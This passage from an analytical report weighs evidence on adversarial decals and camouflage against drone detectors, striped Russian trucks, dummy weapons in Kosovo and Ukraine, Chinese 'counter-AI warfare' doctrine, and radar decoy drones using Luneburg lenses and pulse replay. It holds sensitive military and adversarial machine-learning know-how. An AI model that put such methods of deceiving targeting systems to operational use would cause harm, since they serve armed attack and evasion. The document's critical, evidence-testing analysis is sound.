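Du and colleagues found in digital tests that random patterns alone cut objectness by 22 to 29 per cent in the street and by 51 per cent in the car park. They did not test random patterns on the real cars. In the car park, the computed pattern cut one real car's score by 79 per cent, but it cut the other two cars' scores by 49 and 25 per cent, no more than a random pattern had in the digital tests. Because the digital and physical measures are not quite the same, these results leave open whether the computed pattern worked better on those two cars than a random one would have.

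Shrestha and colleagues (September 2026) compared decals computed to fool detectors with an ordinary cargo marking of the same size. They placed the two-metre decals on vehicles in a computer-generated city and counted only vehicles that the detector had found without a decal. Across four detectors, the computed decals hid 3 to 7 per cent of these vehicles, while the cargo marking hid 1 to 5 per cent. The computed pattern's largest advantage over the cargo marking was 2.6 percentage points.

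The decals worked better against *segmentation models*, which label every pixel instead of drawing boxes. The largest gain was 60 points, but that model had found only 27 per cent of the vehicles in the first place. The gains against most of the others were less than 20 points.

These attacks are difficult partly because one decal has to work on every vehicle and from every view. When Shrestha and colleagues computed a separate pattern for each of 24 pictures, still in printable colours, every pattern defeated the segmentation model. Their single decal for general use succeeded in 42 per cent of the same pictures. A picture in which the model misses a truck may therefore show a pattern that would fail in another picture.

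The clothing described in *VFACamou* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) seems far more effective. It is meant to hide people from drones while using colours that suit the landscape. In digital tests it defeated the detector it was designed against 93 per cent of the time, and seven others between 40 and 96 per cent of the time. The researchers then printed a shirt and trousers, filmed the wearer from a drone, and concluded that the clothing remained effective outdoors.

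That outdoor result is hard to interpret because Yan and colleagues count every frame in which the detector misses the person as a success, and they describe no comparison with someone in ordinary clothes. Frames in which the detector would have missed the person anyway therefore raise the success rate. The team also trained the pattern only for cameras 2 to 18 degrees above the horizontal, so it suits a drone low in the sky better than one overhead.

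### Height and viewing angle

A formula from Shrestha and colleagues shows how quickly distance destroys a printed pattern:

ρ = R × g / s

R is the number of *texels*, the pattern's own small squares of colour, along one side. The other two quantities are g, the metres of ground that one image pixel covers, and s, the length of the pattern's side in metres. Their decal had 256 texels along a two-metre side, and each image pixel covered 5.6 centimetres:

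ρ = 256 × 0.056 / 2 ≈ 7.2

Each image pixel therefore spans about seven texels in each direction and blends about fifty of them into one colour. Showing a light stripe beside a dark one takes at least two pixels, so the camera loses any pattern that repeats at intervals shorter than about 11 centimetres. If the drone doubles its height with the same lens, ρ doubles to 14. In satellite images with 30 centimetres per pixel, ρ is 38 and the whole decal is less than seven pixels wide.

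In simulation, the success rate fell just as steeply with distance. With the camera almost directly overhead, the decal fooled the segmentation model for which the researchers had computed it 69 per cent of the time from 19 to 30 metres, but only 4 per cent of the time from 50 to 63 metres. Averaged over all heights, success fell from 29 per cent when the camera was within 10 degrees of vertical to zero beyond 60 degrees. Changes in lighting had much less effect. The four detectors showed no clear trend, since the decal had hardly affected them at any angle.

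RAND's limit of 100 feet is about 30 metres, close to the height at which this decal lost most of its effect. But Du and colleagues' patches still lowered scores at 60 metres, so there is no universal cut-off. An attack's effect depends on how much ground each pixel covers, which varies with the lens and sensor as well as the height. A sharper camera shows both the truck and the pattern on it more clearly.

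Zhang and colleagues consider the problem nearly insurmountable for high-flying surveillance. They give 250 kilometres as a plausible viewing distance and estimate that a patch might have to be the size of a football field, which is too big for anything that moves. Distance is less of an obstacle with small attack drones, because those in Ukraine use machine vision mainly on the final approach, where a pattern is easiest to resolve.

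Shrestha and colleagues also ran a physical test, on two die-cast model vehicles. They took 24 pairs of photographs, with and without the printed decal, at distances scaled to match real flying heights. In 21 pairs the height fell within the simulated range, and the detector found the vehicle in all 21 despite the decal. This does not show that the decal never works. If its true success rate were p, the chance of 21 failures in a row would be

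(1 − p)²¹

and that chance drops to 5 per cent when p is 13.3 per cent. The researchers therefore give 13.3 per cent as an upper bound. Their simulation had predicted 12.1 per cent, so the test could not distinguish a decal that works as well as predicted from one that does not work at all.

Even this bound is probably too tight. The calculation treats the 21 pairs as independent trials, but they came from only seven camera positions. If pairs from the same position tend to succeed or fail together, the test is closer to seven trials, and the same calculation gives a bound of 35 per cent. The decal succeeded once at a shorter distance, in a pair that the researchers excluded because its height lay outside the simulated range. They warn against applying the bound to full-size vehicles outdoors, and estimate that a clear answer would take about a hundred pairs.

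### One frame in a hundred

A drone records video, so its detector has many chances to identify a target. Zhang and colleagues argue that even a nearly perfect patch on a moving vehicle would therefore fail. If the patch worked in 99 per cent of frames, the detector would still identify the vehicle once every 3.3 seconds, which they think is often enough for good software to track it.

The figure implies a camera that takes 30 frames a second, since 100 frames then last 3.3 seconds. It is correct as an average, but using it to predict what happens in any particular few seconds of video assumes that failures in different frames are independent. If they are, and the drone films the vehicle for ten seconds, or 300 frames, the chance that the patch works in every frame is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent, so the drone will almost certainly detect the vehicle at least once.

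But neighbouring frames show nearly the same scene from nearly the same angle, so a patch that works in one will probably work in the next. In the extreme case, it either works or fails for the whole ten seconds. The patch still fails in one frame in a hundred on average, but the chance of hiding the vehicle throughout is now 99 per cent. Shrestha and colleagues' photographs suggest that effects do cluster this way, because one of their seven camera positions accounted for nearly all of the small drop in confidence they measured.

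Real footage will fall between these cases. A drone that circles for several minutes will probably film the vehicle from some angle at which the patch fails, but one that crosses the area in a few seconds may not. The tracking software also matters, because a program that needs several detections in a row before reporting a target will discard an isolated one. Still, no printed patch in these experiments came near 99 per cent on a real vehicle. A weaker patch would give the detector far more frames in which to find the vehicle, so RAND's conclusion holds more easily than its example suggests.

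### Reflectors in radar images

The RAND team ran its radar experiments entirely on a computer. A *corner reflector* has three metal faces at right angles that send a radar pulse straight back, so it appears as a bright spot. Zhang and colleagues simulated the echo of a reflector about 30 centimetres wide and added it to the centre of each vehicle. The detector's mean average precision fell from 57 to 32 per cent. Reflectors placed randomly in the scene had no effect. Because the detector also had to classify each vehicle as one of ten types, some of the drop may come from wrong labels rather than missed vehicles.

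The researchers then retrained the detector on images with reflectors, and its precision returned to 56 per cent. They conclude that reflectors are a poor way to hide from such software, partly because bright spots attract attention and may prompt the other side to send a camera. But the retraining covered only a single reflector at the centre of a vehicle. They expect that larger reflectors, which they did not test, could obscure a whole scene from both people and software.

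Retraining also takes time. Zhang and colleagues estimate that developing a countermeasure takes days to weeks, and that a software update can then go out within hours. Before that, the defender has to notice the trick, and how long that takes depends on spot checks and luck. In a long war, the defender may miss some targets because of this delay, but a crisis between two governments could be over before the update arrives.

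The report also compares computed deception with cruder methods, using software that identifies speakers in voice recordings. The software identified the right speaker in 82 per cent of Mandarin clips. A computed disturbance reduced this to 70 per cent, simple static to 56 per cent, and a lower sampling rate to 32 per cent. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the computed attack was designed to fool transcription software, but the two cruder methods also required no knowledge of the model. These results fit the report's wider judgement that an army trying to hide something usually has more practical options than an adversarial patch.

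### What public tests cannot show about military systems

The detectors in these physical tests were public designs that researchers had adapted with modest resources. RAND's detectors each took between one and eight hours to train on overhead images. The companion paper makes no claims about models heavily optimised for a particular setting. It also predicts that many practical systems will have the same limitations as its own, relying on a ready-made model and a fairly small set of relevant images.

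A fielded system may also combine several sensors, follow objects over time and send its reports to a person. A patch would then have to work at every stage, and the physical experiments tested only the first. But an attacker who had captured the real model could test patterns on it at leisure, with better cameras and materials than a university can afford. Secrecy also distorts the published record, because an army would have good reason not to publish a reliable pattern it had found or a test its own software had failed.

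The largest gap concerns false targets, which Zhang and colleagues left for later work. The companion paper did look for false detections and found many when the team photographed its patches close up with a phone, but the team could not attribute any in the drone footage to a patch. None of these teams tested from the air whether a printed pattern can make a detector report a specific military object, such as a missile launcher, where there is none.

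## Do decoys and camouflage fool machines in the field?

An army can make the enemy see a launcher where there is none by building a dummy, without using a printed pattern. Both sides in Ukraine build dummies, and Russia also imports them. *Russische Attrappen im Ukraine-Krieg* ("Russian dummies in the Ukraine war"; Brüggmann, 2026) reports imports worth about 110 million euros, mostly from China. They include dummy fighter aircraft, helicopters, tanks, air-defence systems and rocket launchers, and the customs code suggests that they were plastic sheeting rather than steel.

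### What a dummy has to imitate

The features a dummy needs depend on the sensor. An ordinary camera records its outline, proportions, colour and shadow. A thermal camera also shows where it is warm, and an unheated inflatable tank will not show the bright patch a running engine produces. Plastic film returns little radar energy, so a dummy meant to fool radar needs metal or reflectors. One meant to fool an enemy listening post has to transmit. Brüggmann writes that the inflatables now imitate the heat and radio emissions of real vehicles and can deceive radar. How well they do so will depend on the sensor and the distance.

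A decoy's surroundings matter too, because heavy vehicles leave tracks and crews move about. Phil Haun flew American A-10 attack aircraft over Kosovo in 1999 and returned eleven years later to check some of the strikes. In *Attacking Fielded Forces*, Haun (2019) describes muddy tracks leading from freshly dug earth banks to a long metal barn. Haun inferred that Serbian tanks were inside and attacked the barn, and other aircraft followed. The tanks had left the day before, and the bombs destroyed a farmer's tractor, car and 60 sheep. These tracks were real, but if tracks alone can persuade an experienced pilot, a deceiver has good reason to make some around a dummy.

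Ukrainian crews also simulate activity around their decoys. Alexander and Burlison, two American air-defence officers assigned to support Ukraine, describe dummy Patriot batteries in an article for West Point's Modern War Institute. Patriot is the American system that Ukraine relies on to shoot down ballistic missiles. A team stays near each dummy to move the fake radar and launchers, and people tend to it after a strike, which encourages the Russians to think they hit something valuable. Real Patriot units keep their radar transmissions to a minimum, so a silent dummy does not stand out.

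Alexander and Burlison call these dummies "medium fidelity". Their builders use painted wood, metal and parts from broken equipment, which is good enough because the reconnaissance drones that find them send back poor video. The video is poor because both armies prefer cheap, expendable drones and because jamming limits its quality. At 30 centimetres per pixel, a one-metre generator is about three pixels long, too few to show whether it is the right model.

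A careful viewer may still spot the generator when replaying the strike video, but by then the real battery has had time to fire or move. A dummy therefore only has to withstand whatever inspection the enemy can make before shooting. Software shortens that inspection if it sends a target straight to a weapon, and could lengthen it if it frees analysts to look more closely at fewer objects.

### What NATO hit in Kosovo

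During NATO's 78-day bombing of Yugoslavia in 1999, Serbian forces in Kosovo hid their armour and put out dummies. Haun and other A-10 pilots searched for targets by eye and with binoculars from above 10,000 feet (about three kilometres). The campaign involved no trained recognition models, so it provides a baseline for how well dummies fool people.

Estimates of what the aircraft hit differ enormously. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *True Blue* (2000) sets them side by side:

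| Estimate | Tanks and self-propelled guns | Armoured personnel carriers | Artillery and mortars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon, June 1999 | 120 | 220 | 450 |
| NATO review, September 1999 | 93 | 153 | 389 |
| Serbian military, June 1999 | 13 | 6 | 27 |
| Newsweek, May 2000 | 14 | 18 | 20 |

The article's author, Rebecca Grant, had been a consultant to the US Air Force on the campaign and defends NATO's figures. NATO counted a strike as successful if the aircrew's report agreed with at least one other source, such as cockpit video or a later photograph. Newsweek used a working draft by investigators who had examined sites on the ground and found few wrecks. Grant says the gap exists because the Serbs removed damaged vehicles. Their army had time to do this, but Yugoslavia's arms-control declarations, if truthful, show that it had only nine fewer main battle tanks in 2000 than in 1999.

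NATO investigators classed 9 of 181 reported strikes on tanks and self-propelled guns as strikes on decoys, according to Castle (1999), *Doubts still linger over Nato's war evidence*. They found wrecks for 26 of the reported strikes, accepted another 67 on other evidence, classed 19 as duplicates, and could not confirm the remaining 60.

Removing the duplicates leaves 162 reports. Decoys account for 9 of these, or about 6 per cent, if none of the unconfirmed strikes hit a decoy, and for 69, or 43 per cent, if all of them did. The true share could be higher still, because a cockpit video can confirm that a bomb hit something tank-shaped without confirming that it was a tank. For all types of vehicle and gun, Grant gives 25 decoys among 1,102 validated strikes, or about 2 per cent, but this excludes every strike that NATO failed to validate.

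Haun often did not try to tell dummies from tanks, because the difference was hard to see from medium altitude. Pilots attacked whatever they found, and if a target disappeared when the bomb struck, it had probably been a decoy. Attacking everything makes sense when targets are rare and bombs plentiful, since wasting a bomb matters less than letting a tank escape. In the terms used for recognition models, the pilots set a low alarm threshold, accepting more false positives in return for fewer false negatives. Haun warns that the waste becomes serious when a force depends on a limited stock of precision weapons.

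Haun also thinks the argument over wrecks misses the point. Serbian troops hid their tanks and went on expelling people from their villages using civilian cars, which NATO's rules protected. Dummies may have helped their armour survive, but the troops could also keep it hidden because they didn't need it for the expulsions.

### Dummies and mannequins in Ukraine

Russian officials claimed in May 2025 that they had destroyed at least five Ukrainian Patriot systems, and claimed as many as five more later that year. Ukraine had received only seven batteries by October and was still using Patriots to defend itself. Alexander and Burlison see this as proof that the dummies work. The claims are consistent with that, but governments also exaggerate their successes, and a "system" in a Russian claim may be a single radar or launcher rather than a whole battery. In the typical attack they describe,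 the dummy deceives people, because a drone crew and a team of analysts pick the target.

In the clearest single case, from January 2026, a Russian BM-35 drone flew to an air base near Kropyvnytskyi, some 200 kilometres behind the front, and struck what looked like one of Ukraine's F-16 fighters. Euromaidan Press' *Russia just blew up a fake F-16* points out that in the drone's video the air intake is the wrong shape and the wings droop. Rubicon, the Russian unit that flew the drone, conceded that the aircraft was a fake. An operator steers this kind of first-person-view drone by watching its camera feed, so the dummy probably fooled a person. Nothing in the article suggests that software chose the target. As far as is known, Russia lost one drone, and perhaps the chance to hit a real aircraft with it.

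A dummy Kozerog launcher that Ukraine's 42nd Brigade filmed was also meant to fool human operators, according to Defense Express' *russian Forces Use Decoy Kozerog Launcher to Mislead Ukrainian Drone Reconnaissance (Video)*, published on 2 December 2026. When Russian artillery fires, Ukrainian drone crews search for the gun. The Russians leave a dummy in view near the well-hidden real weapon, hoping the crews will find the dummy and stop searching. The brigade's spokesman, Oleksii Falin, says the Russians did the same with a damaged tank, disguising it as the one that had just fired. The brigade recognised both deceptions.

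Some recent decoys may have been meant to fool machines. In November 2026 the Telegram channel Exilenova+ published pictures of mannequins in military gear beside roads in occupied Ukraine, posed as the mobile teams that shoot down drones. The channel's analysts thought this was "likely an attempt to counter AI-powered drones" that find and attack targets by themselves, as Militarnyi's *Russia Uses Mannequins to Set Up Decoy Mobile Fire Team Positions* (2026) reports. They inferred this from photographs, and neither the channel nor Militarnyi reports a drone attacking a mannequin. The mannequins might equally be meant to fool Ukrainian drone pilots, who had been hunting the real teams since at least May.

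According to the Russian news site Lenta.ru, a Russian battalion chief of staff told the army newspaper *Krasnaya Zvezda* that soldiers had entered the town of Kostiantynivka with mannequins in camouflage, and that the trick had helped the advance. This is weak evidence because both the officer and the newspaper belong to the army that used the mannequins.

These cases cannot establish a success rate, because armies choose what to publish. A brigade posts the decoys it has spotted and does not know about the ones it missed. The side that deployed the decoys knows more about which ones drew fire, but has little reason to reveal this while they still work.

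### Tyres on bombers

The tyres placed on Russian aircraft are a different sort of deception, since they hide a real target. When they appeared in August 2023, the American defence site TWZ suggested that they were meant to confuse cruise missiles and drones with *image-matching seekers*, which compare the view from a camera with stored pictures of the target. Such a seeker need not contain a trained recognition model, but tyres could disrupt either method because they break up the outline of the wing.

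Schuyler Moore of US Central Command later said that many computer-vision models struggle with such an aircraft. Newdick treats this remark as confirmation, which is too strong, because Moore was giving an example in a wider discussion of AI and data and did not say which models had failed or how often. The remark also doesn't show what the Russians intended or whether any weapon in flight has missed a bomber because of the tyres. The American-funded broadcaster RFE/RL reports that Russia has also painted outlines of aircraft and submarines at its bases to lure missiles onto empty concrete, but it does not report whether this has worked.

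### The dispute over striped trucks

Pictures of striped Russian trucks spread in late May 2026, soon after Ukraine stepped up drone attacks on supply roads far behind the front. Some trucks have straight zebra stripes and others a swirling, leaf-like pattern, and the paint covers even the wheels. Russian bloggers said the paint was meant to confuse the Hornet, an American-made drone that reportedly costs $6,000. In the Hornet's "choose-and-forget" mode, its software may flag an object, an operator selects it, and the drone dives at it without further steering.

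Geert De Cubber, an engineer at Belgium's military academy, told RFE/RL that painted stripes would "certainly have an effect" if they were missing from a model's training pictures. Todd Humphreys, an engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, agreed that the stripes make the trucks look unlike the training data. *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026), a note from Humphreys's Radionavigation Laboratory, calls the underlying weakness "brittleness", meaning that a model depends on a few very specific features.

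According to De Cubber, this is harder to fix because military models have to stay narrow. A developer who trains a model on military buses does not want it to report school buses too. A model that accepts only a close match to a known military truck is less likely to pick out a civilian truck, but it is also easier to confuse with paint.

Branka Marijan, a researcher at the Canadian peace organisation Project Ploughshares, told France 24 that the zebra stripes painted on Russian trucks in Ukraine offer very little protection if a drone relies mainly on a thermal camera. Ukrainian drones reportedly combine thermal cameras with ordinary ones, Marijan noted (*Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage*, France 24 report carried by Modern Ghana, 2026). Nick Reynolds of the British defence institute RUSI told the same reporters that much depends on how the drone combines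 its cameras and on whether the paint itself reduces the heat a truck gives off.

Several Russian military bloggers are doubtful too. One channel reported an experiment in which the chatbots Perplexity, Gemini and Grok identified both the truck and its striped camouflage, according to Charter 97's *The Russian Military Has Started Repainting Military Equipment "under Zebra Color* (2026). This is weak evidence about drones, because the chatbots run on large computers and have learned from an enormous range of pictures, whereas a cheap drone has to run a much smaller model on moving, often blurred video. The channel asserted that the Hornet's simpler software would cope as well, but had not tested it.

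A human operator who sees a striped truck will recognise it at once. A spokesman for Brave1, a Ukrainian government-backed innovation programme, told RFE/RL that a human always authorises a strike, and Humphreys's laboratory wrote in July 2026 that people still fly the battlefield drones remotely.

That objection is strong only if the person is watching the video. Suppose that one operator supervises several Hornets and looks mainly at the objects their software has flagged. If the stripes keep a truck's score below the alarm threshold, the software draws no box and the operator may never look at the truck, so the paint can work even though a human approves every strike. Newdick similarly suggests that the stripes are meant for the search phase and have value only where Ukrainians are unlikely to see the truck themselves, either directly or through a camera.

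Neither side of this dispute has published a measurement. A fair test would compare how often the same drones detect striped and plain trucks on the same roads in the same weeks. Ukraine may well have the recordings to run this test, but Brave1's spokesman declined to discuss specifics and said only that the Ukrainians were continuously adapting.

### How long a paint scheme lasts

Even if the stripes work, they will not work for long. Humphreys expects that developers would need to retrain the model on thousands of images of painted vehicles, and the Russians could then change the pattern and restart the cycle. Lauren Kahn of Georgetown's CSET expects Ukraine to update its software once its drones have encountered enough striped trucks. Artificial images could speed up retraining, since a developer can paint stripes on a computer model of a truck and render it from every angle.

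The advantage depends on which side is faster. Let T be the time from the appearance of a new pattern until the retrained software reaches the drones, and P the time needed to repaint the trucks. If the painters start again only when the new software arrives, the paint protects the trucks for this share of the time:

T / (T + P)

If, for example, retraining the drones took 20 days and repainting the trucks took 10, the paint would work two thirds of the time. During the other ten days, painted trucks may be worse off than unpainted ones. If developers have trained drones to hunt for the stripes, the paint gives the trucks away, because, as Newdick notes, nothing else on the battlefield looks like it. The painters would also have to work out from their losses that the software had changed.

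Marijan warns that a model retrained too aggressively on one pattern may flag things that merely look similar, such as a logo on a civilian vehicle or a design printed on a building. Ukraine would then have introduced false positives into its own software while correcting for the false negatives Russia tried to cause. If an operator or an autonomous drone acted on one of these false positives, the result would be a false engagement that Russia had not planned.

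The cycle could also end if a model trained on hundreds of paint schemes learns to ignore paint and rely on shape, because a new pattern would then not help. Newdick says it is unclear how hard it would be to overcome an unlimited supply of patterns, and cites Moore's concern that programmers could spend a lot of time on each one for very little gain.

### Who pays more for a dummy

Maurin proposes two tests of whether deception is worthwhile. The first is whether the enemy spends more on attacking a decoy than the deceiver spent on it, and the second is whether the decoy gives the deceiver freedom of action. The price comparison makes airborne radar decoys attractive against costly interceptor missiles, but on the ground it often favours the side attacking the decoy. Even at one dollar to the euro, the 110 million euros that Russia spent on imported dummies would buy about 18,000 Hornets.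 If Ukraine attacked the dummies only with drones of that price, it would have to waste about that many before Russia came out ahead on money alone.

But a dummy can lose this comparison and still be worth having, because its main job is to save the real thing. Suppose an army has R real launchers and D dummies, the attacker recognises and ignores a share q of the dummies, and each of W weapons destroys a different one of the remaining objects. The expected number of real launchers lost is

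L = W × R / (R + D(1 − q))

With 10 weapons against 10 launchers and no dummies, the army loses all 10. Twenty perfect dummies reduce the expected loss to 3.3. If the attacker sees through half of them, the expected loss is 5, so mediocre dummies are still useful. The formula also illustrates Haun's point about plentiful bombs. With 30 weapons against 10 launchers and 20 perfect dummies, the attacker can hit everything, and the dummies save no launchers.

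Dummies also take up analysts' time. If an analyst needs five minutes to check a suspicious object, 100 dummies take more than eight hours, even if the analyst rejects every one. Alexander and Burlison see this delay as the main benefit because it gives a real battery time to move.

Whether dummies can overload software in the same way is an open question. Maurin suggests that a new false signature may fool a system the first few times it appears, but that a system trained on confirmed examples will label it a known fake. Even a rejected decoy may use up analysts' attention or the classifier's capacity. Maurin sells decoys and so has a reason to overstate how well they work against machines, but presents both effects only as hypotheses.

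### Chinese plans to deceive an opponent's AI

China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) has gone further than either side in Ukraine in turning such ideas into published doctrine. Defense One's *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive* summarises articles in the army newspaper *PLA Daily* and studies by Chinese military researchers. These describe "counter-AI warfare", which treats an opponent's AI as a target with three parts: data, algorithms and computing power.

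Attacks on data include most of the methods described so far. Troops can use coatings and emitters to give a vehicle the radar, heat and visual profile of a different one, and can imitate its engine vibrations. They can also insert corrupted examples into the opponent's data. Attacks on algorithms use inputs designed to exploit a model's weak points. The writers propose attacking computing power by striking data centres and communications links, or by flooding the enemy's sensors with so much electromagnetic noise that its computers cannot keep up. A dummy that a model correctly rejects could still help overload those computers, since the model has to process it.

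The PLA has also practised using decoys, in an exercise at Zhurihe, a training ground in the Gobi Desert. The Blue force fired on what it thought was the Red force's artillery, but many of the targets were dummy guns and what the Red commander called "professional stand-ins", which reproduced the signatures of troops and units. These decoys misled Blue's sensors and its AI-assisted targeting, and Blue gave away its own firing positions by shooting. By the time the umpires stopped the exercise, Red had destroyed more than half of Blue's firing units.

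This is the only one of these cases with a military account of dummies misleading AI-assisted targeting. The account comes from the winning commander, and it does not separate the software's mistakes from those of the officers using it. The exercise's outcome also depended on the umpires and on the quality of Blue's software. Still, the result suggests that dummies can do more than waste shells, because a force that fires at one also reveals its own position.

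Chinese units also train to resist deception. In August 2023 an air force drone regiment added "real and fake targets" to its drills, so its pilots had to tell decoys from genuine equipment. *PLA Daily* has warned that commanders may come to depend on their technology and should learn when to overrule it. It proposes putting deception into simulations and war games, where instructors can see which officers override a wrong algorithm and have them explain why.

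## How do false signals create targets or hide real ones?

A dummy gun has to look real on camera, but a defender usually first detects an airborne object by its radar echo, which carries far less detail than a photograph and is easier to imitate.

### What a radar measures

A radar sends out a pulse of radio waves and times the echo. If the echo returns after a time t, and c is the speed of light, the distance is

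R = c × t / 2

because the pulse travels out and back. An echo that arrives after 200 microseconds comes from 30 kilometres away. The direction of the antenna gives the bearing, and a slight shift in the echo's frequency gives the speed at which the object is approaching.

Size is harder to infer. The power of the echo is roughly

P = k × σ / R⁴

where k depends on the radar itself and σ is the *radar cross-section*, the target's apparent size in square metres. Distance enters to the fourth power because the waves spread out on the way there and again on the way back. Since the radar already knows R, it can work out σ. But σ depends on shape and material as much as on bulk, so a small object that reflects well can look larger than a big one that doesn't.

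Russia's decoy drones exploit this with a *Luneburg lens*, a ball made of layers that bend radio waves more strongly towards the centre. The lens focuses the radar's waves on a metal coating at its far side, and the reflected waves retrace their path towards the radar. A plain metal ball scatters them in every direction. For an ideal lens of radius a and radio waves of length λ,

σ = 4π³a⁴ / λ²

In theory, a lens with a radius of 10 centimetres has a radar cross-section (σ) of about 14 square metres at a wavelength of 3 centimetres, compared with 0.03 for a metal ball of the same size. Real lenses lose some of this, but one this size can still return a stronger radar echo than the foam airframe that carries it.

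The same lens would appear only about a tenth as large to a radar using 10-centimetre waves. A defender with radars at different wavelengths might therefore notice that the echoes do not match a real drone's. It is not publicly known whether Ukraine compares echoes in this way.

A decoy's movement can also give it away. In early 2023 Russia hung radar reflectors from balloons, apparently without success, according to *Deceptively Simple*, an article on the naval website Covert Shores. A balloon drifts with the wind, which probably made it easy to tell from a drone holding a steady course.

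### Decoys that answer the radar

A lens can only reflect the energy that reaches it, but an active decoy amplifies the radar's pulse and transmits it back, so a small airframe can return the echo of a fighter or a bomber. The American Miniature Air-Launched Decoy (MALD) works this way. It looks like a small cruise missile and flies a route programmed before launch. Ukraine has carried MALDs on its Soviet-era MiG-29 fighters, and *Deceptively Simple* gives their range as about 930 kilometres. The article describes them as likely to fool even sophisticated air defences, but they are scarce, and each needs an aircraft to launch it.

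More elaborate equipment stores a digital copy of the pulse and replays it after a chosen delay. Because the radar converts delay into distance, a copy sent 10 microseconds late appears as a second object 1.5 kilometres behind the first. Several copies look like several aircraft, and a small change in frequency gives a copy a false speed.

Replay can also hide a real aircraft. The equipment first covers the true echo with a stronger copy, then delays the copy a little more with each pulse. If the radar's tracking software follows the stronger echo, the track drifts away from the aircraft.

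The copies of the radar's pulses all come from the same transmitter, so the false aircraft normally lie along one line from the radar. A second radar elsewhere can show whether anything is there. A radar can also vary its pulses so that an old recording no longer matches.

### How many of the drones are decoys

Russia conceived its decoy campaign, Operation False Target, in late 2022. The Associated Press' *Operation False Target* reported that by November 2024, more than half of the drones Russia was sending at Ukraine were unarmed decoys. The figure came from an anonymous person familiar with Russian drone production and from Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian electronics expert. The main factory, at Alabuga in central Russia, was then making about 40 unarmed drones and 10 armed ones a day.

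Later figures are mostly somewhat lower. *Ukrainian Air Force reveals tactics of Russian drone attacks on Ukraine* (Romanenko, 2025) reports that Yurii Ihnat, the Ukrainian air force's spokesman, said in February 2025 that half the drones were decoys. That July, a Ukrainian official said most of the record 728 drones Russia launched in one night were decoys, according to *Occupiers increase drone attacks using decoys* (Interfax-Ukraine, 2025). In September, Ukraine began to publish approximate numbers of armed drones. The armed shares that Anokhin (2026) calculates from these numbers in *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine* imply that about 40 per cent of drones were decoys in the last four months of the year. *OSINT* (Militarnyi, 2026) puts the decoy share at 30 to 40 per cent in May 2026, and *Over 8,000 drones a month* (Frontliner, 2026)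 puts it at 35 to 40 per cent in large attacks that summer.

The figures don't all measure the same thing, so they can't be read as a steady decline. The share also varies from raid to raid, and on the night of 5 December 2025 only about 300 of 653 drones were armed. Anokhin estimates that 59 per cent of the drones launched in 2025 as a whole were armed. But the estimate for every month before September is exactly 59 per cent, so it appears to apply the autumn ratio to the earlier months. It therefore can't be used to check whether the officials who spoke of half or more earlier in the year were right.

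The summer figures may have been out of date by autumn 2026, because Russia was switching to jet-powered attack drones. *Russia adapts decoy drone for one-way attacks* (Rushton, 2026) reports that Ihnat counted more than 4,000 jet-powered and 4,740 propeller-driven drones in October. That count does not separate out decoys. The two usual types, the foam Gerbera and the wooden Parodiya, have propellers, so if decoys still made up 40 per cent of all launches, they would have been nearly three quarters of the propeller drones. *Росія запускає до 200 ударних дронів щоночі та понад 100 вдень* ("Russia launches up to 200 strike drones every night and over 100 by day"; Ukrinform, 2026) reports that jets reached 95 per cent of the total on some days in November. Few Gerberas can have been launched on those days, unless the figure covers only armed drones.

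The change also weakens the disguise, because a slow foam drone with a lens can imitate a Shahed's echo but not the speed of a jet flying at 500 or 600 kilometres an hour. Russia would need a faster decoy, which would cost more, and *Deceptively Simple* notes that decoys often already cost almost as much as the real thing.

### What a decoy costs the defender

Ihnat told the Associated Press that to the air force, an incoming drone is "just a point on the radar", with a speed, a direction and an altitude. He explained in Ukrinform's *Ukrainian Air Force warns of threat from decoy drones* that crews may later tell a decoy from a Shahed by its sound or appearance. By then they have less time to shoot.

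A Gerbera costs $2,000 to $3,000 and an armed Shahed $50,000 to $70,000, according to Frontliner. A defender who fires a $500,000 missile at a Gerbera spends about 200 times what Russia spent on it. But Ukraine's Sting interceptor drone costs about $2,500, according to Maurin, so using one against a Gerbera costs roughly as much as the Gerbera itself.

Price alone seldom gives the defender a reason to hold fire. Suppose a share p of the incoming drones is armed, an armed one would do damage worth D, and an interceptor costs c. Firing is worthwhile when

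p × D > c

If 60 per cent of the drones are armed, a Sting is worth using whenever the expected damage exceeds about $4,200, and the missile whenever it exceeds about $830,000. A power station is worth far more than either amount. This rule fails when interceptors run short, because firing at a decoy may leave nothing for the armed drone behind it. Decoys mainly do harm by using up interceptors, reloading time and crews' attention.

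It is difficult to measure how much decoys help Russia. Anokhin calculates that 17 per cent of all drones launched in December 2025 hit something, or about 29 per cent of the armed ones. Counting decoys as interceptions makes the defence look better than it was. But the hit rate was usually lowest in the biggest raids. On 26 December, Russia launched 519 drones and scored 25 hits. If decoys mainly helped the armed drones flying beside them, one would expect the biggest raids to have the highest hit rates, although big raids also go deeper into defended territory, which could lower the rate.

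Anokhin argues that these raids are mainly meant to exhaust the defences so that missiles can get through. That is plausible, but missiles can also get through more often when there are fewer drones. Welsch (2026), in *Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol XIX*, records that Russia launched 15 per cent fewer drones in July 2026 than in June, yet Ukraine intercepted a smaller share of the missiles. Welsch points to a shortage of interceptors and steeper missile flight paths.

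A decoy that the crew recognises may still be dangerous. According to Rushton, Ukraine's military intelligence has described the Gerbera-2, an enlarged version of the Gerbera decoy with a 25-kilogram warhead and a range of 1,200 kilometres. Once some Gerberas carry warheads, a crew that recognises one still cannot safely let it pass.

Russia also disguises armed drones as more dangerous ones. Kyiv Post's *Russia Fits Fake Missiles on Shahed Drones to Mislead Ukrainian Defenses* reports that Russia began using mock-ups after fitting a real R-60 air-to-air missile to a Shahed in late 2025. Beskrestnov, by then an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister, said the aim was to frighten Ukrainian aircrews and draw interceptor teams towards an apparently important target. Military specialists who showed downed drones to the news agency Ukrinform in June 2026 also listed an imitation missile among the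 loads found on Shaheds. The mock-up deceives anyone who sees it, directly or through a camera.

Ukraine uses decoys as well. One model, made by Slobidka Aerocompany, is a plastic pipe with crude wings, a small electric motor and a radar reflector. Radar waves pass through the plastic, so the reflector produces most of the echo. Two Ukrainian military sources cited in Euromaidan Press' *Russians discover Ukraine uses decoy drones, just like them* said that decoys draw fire so that armed drones can fly past while the defenders reload. Ukraine also makes a long-range decoy called Spectr, according to Maurin. There are no comparable figures for how many Russian missiles Ukraine's decoys have used up.

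### False positions and ships that were never there

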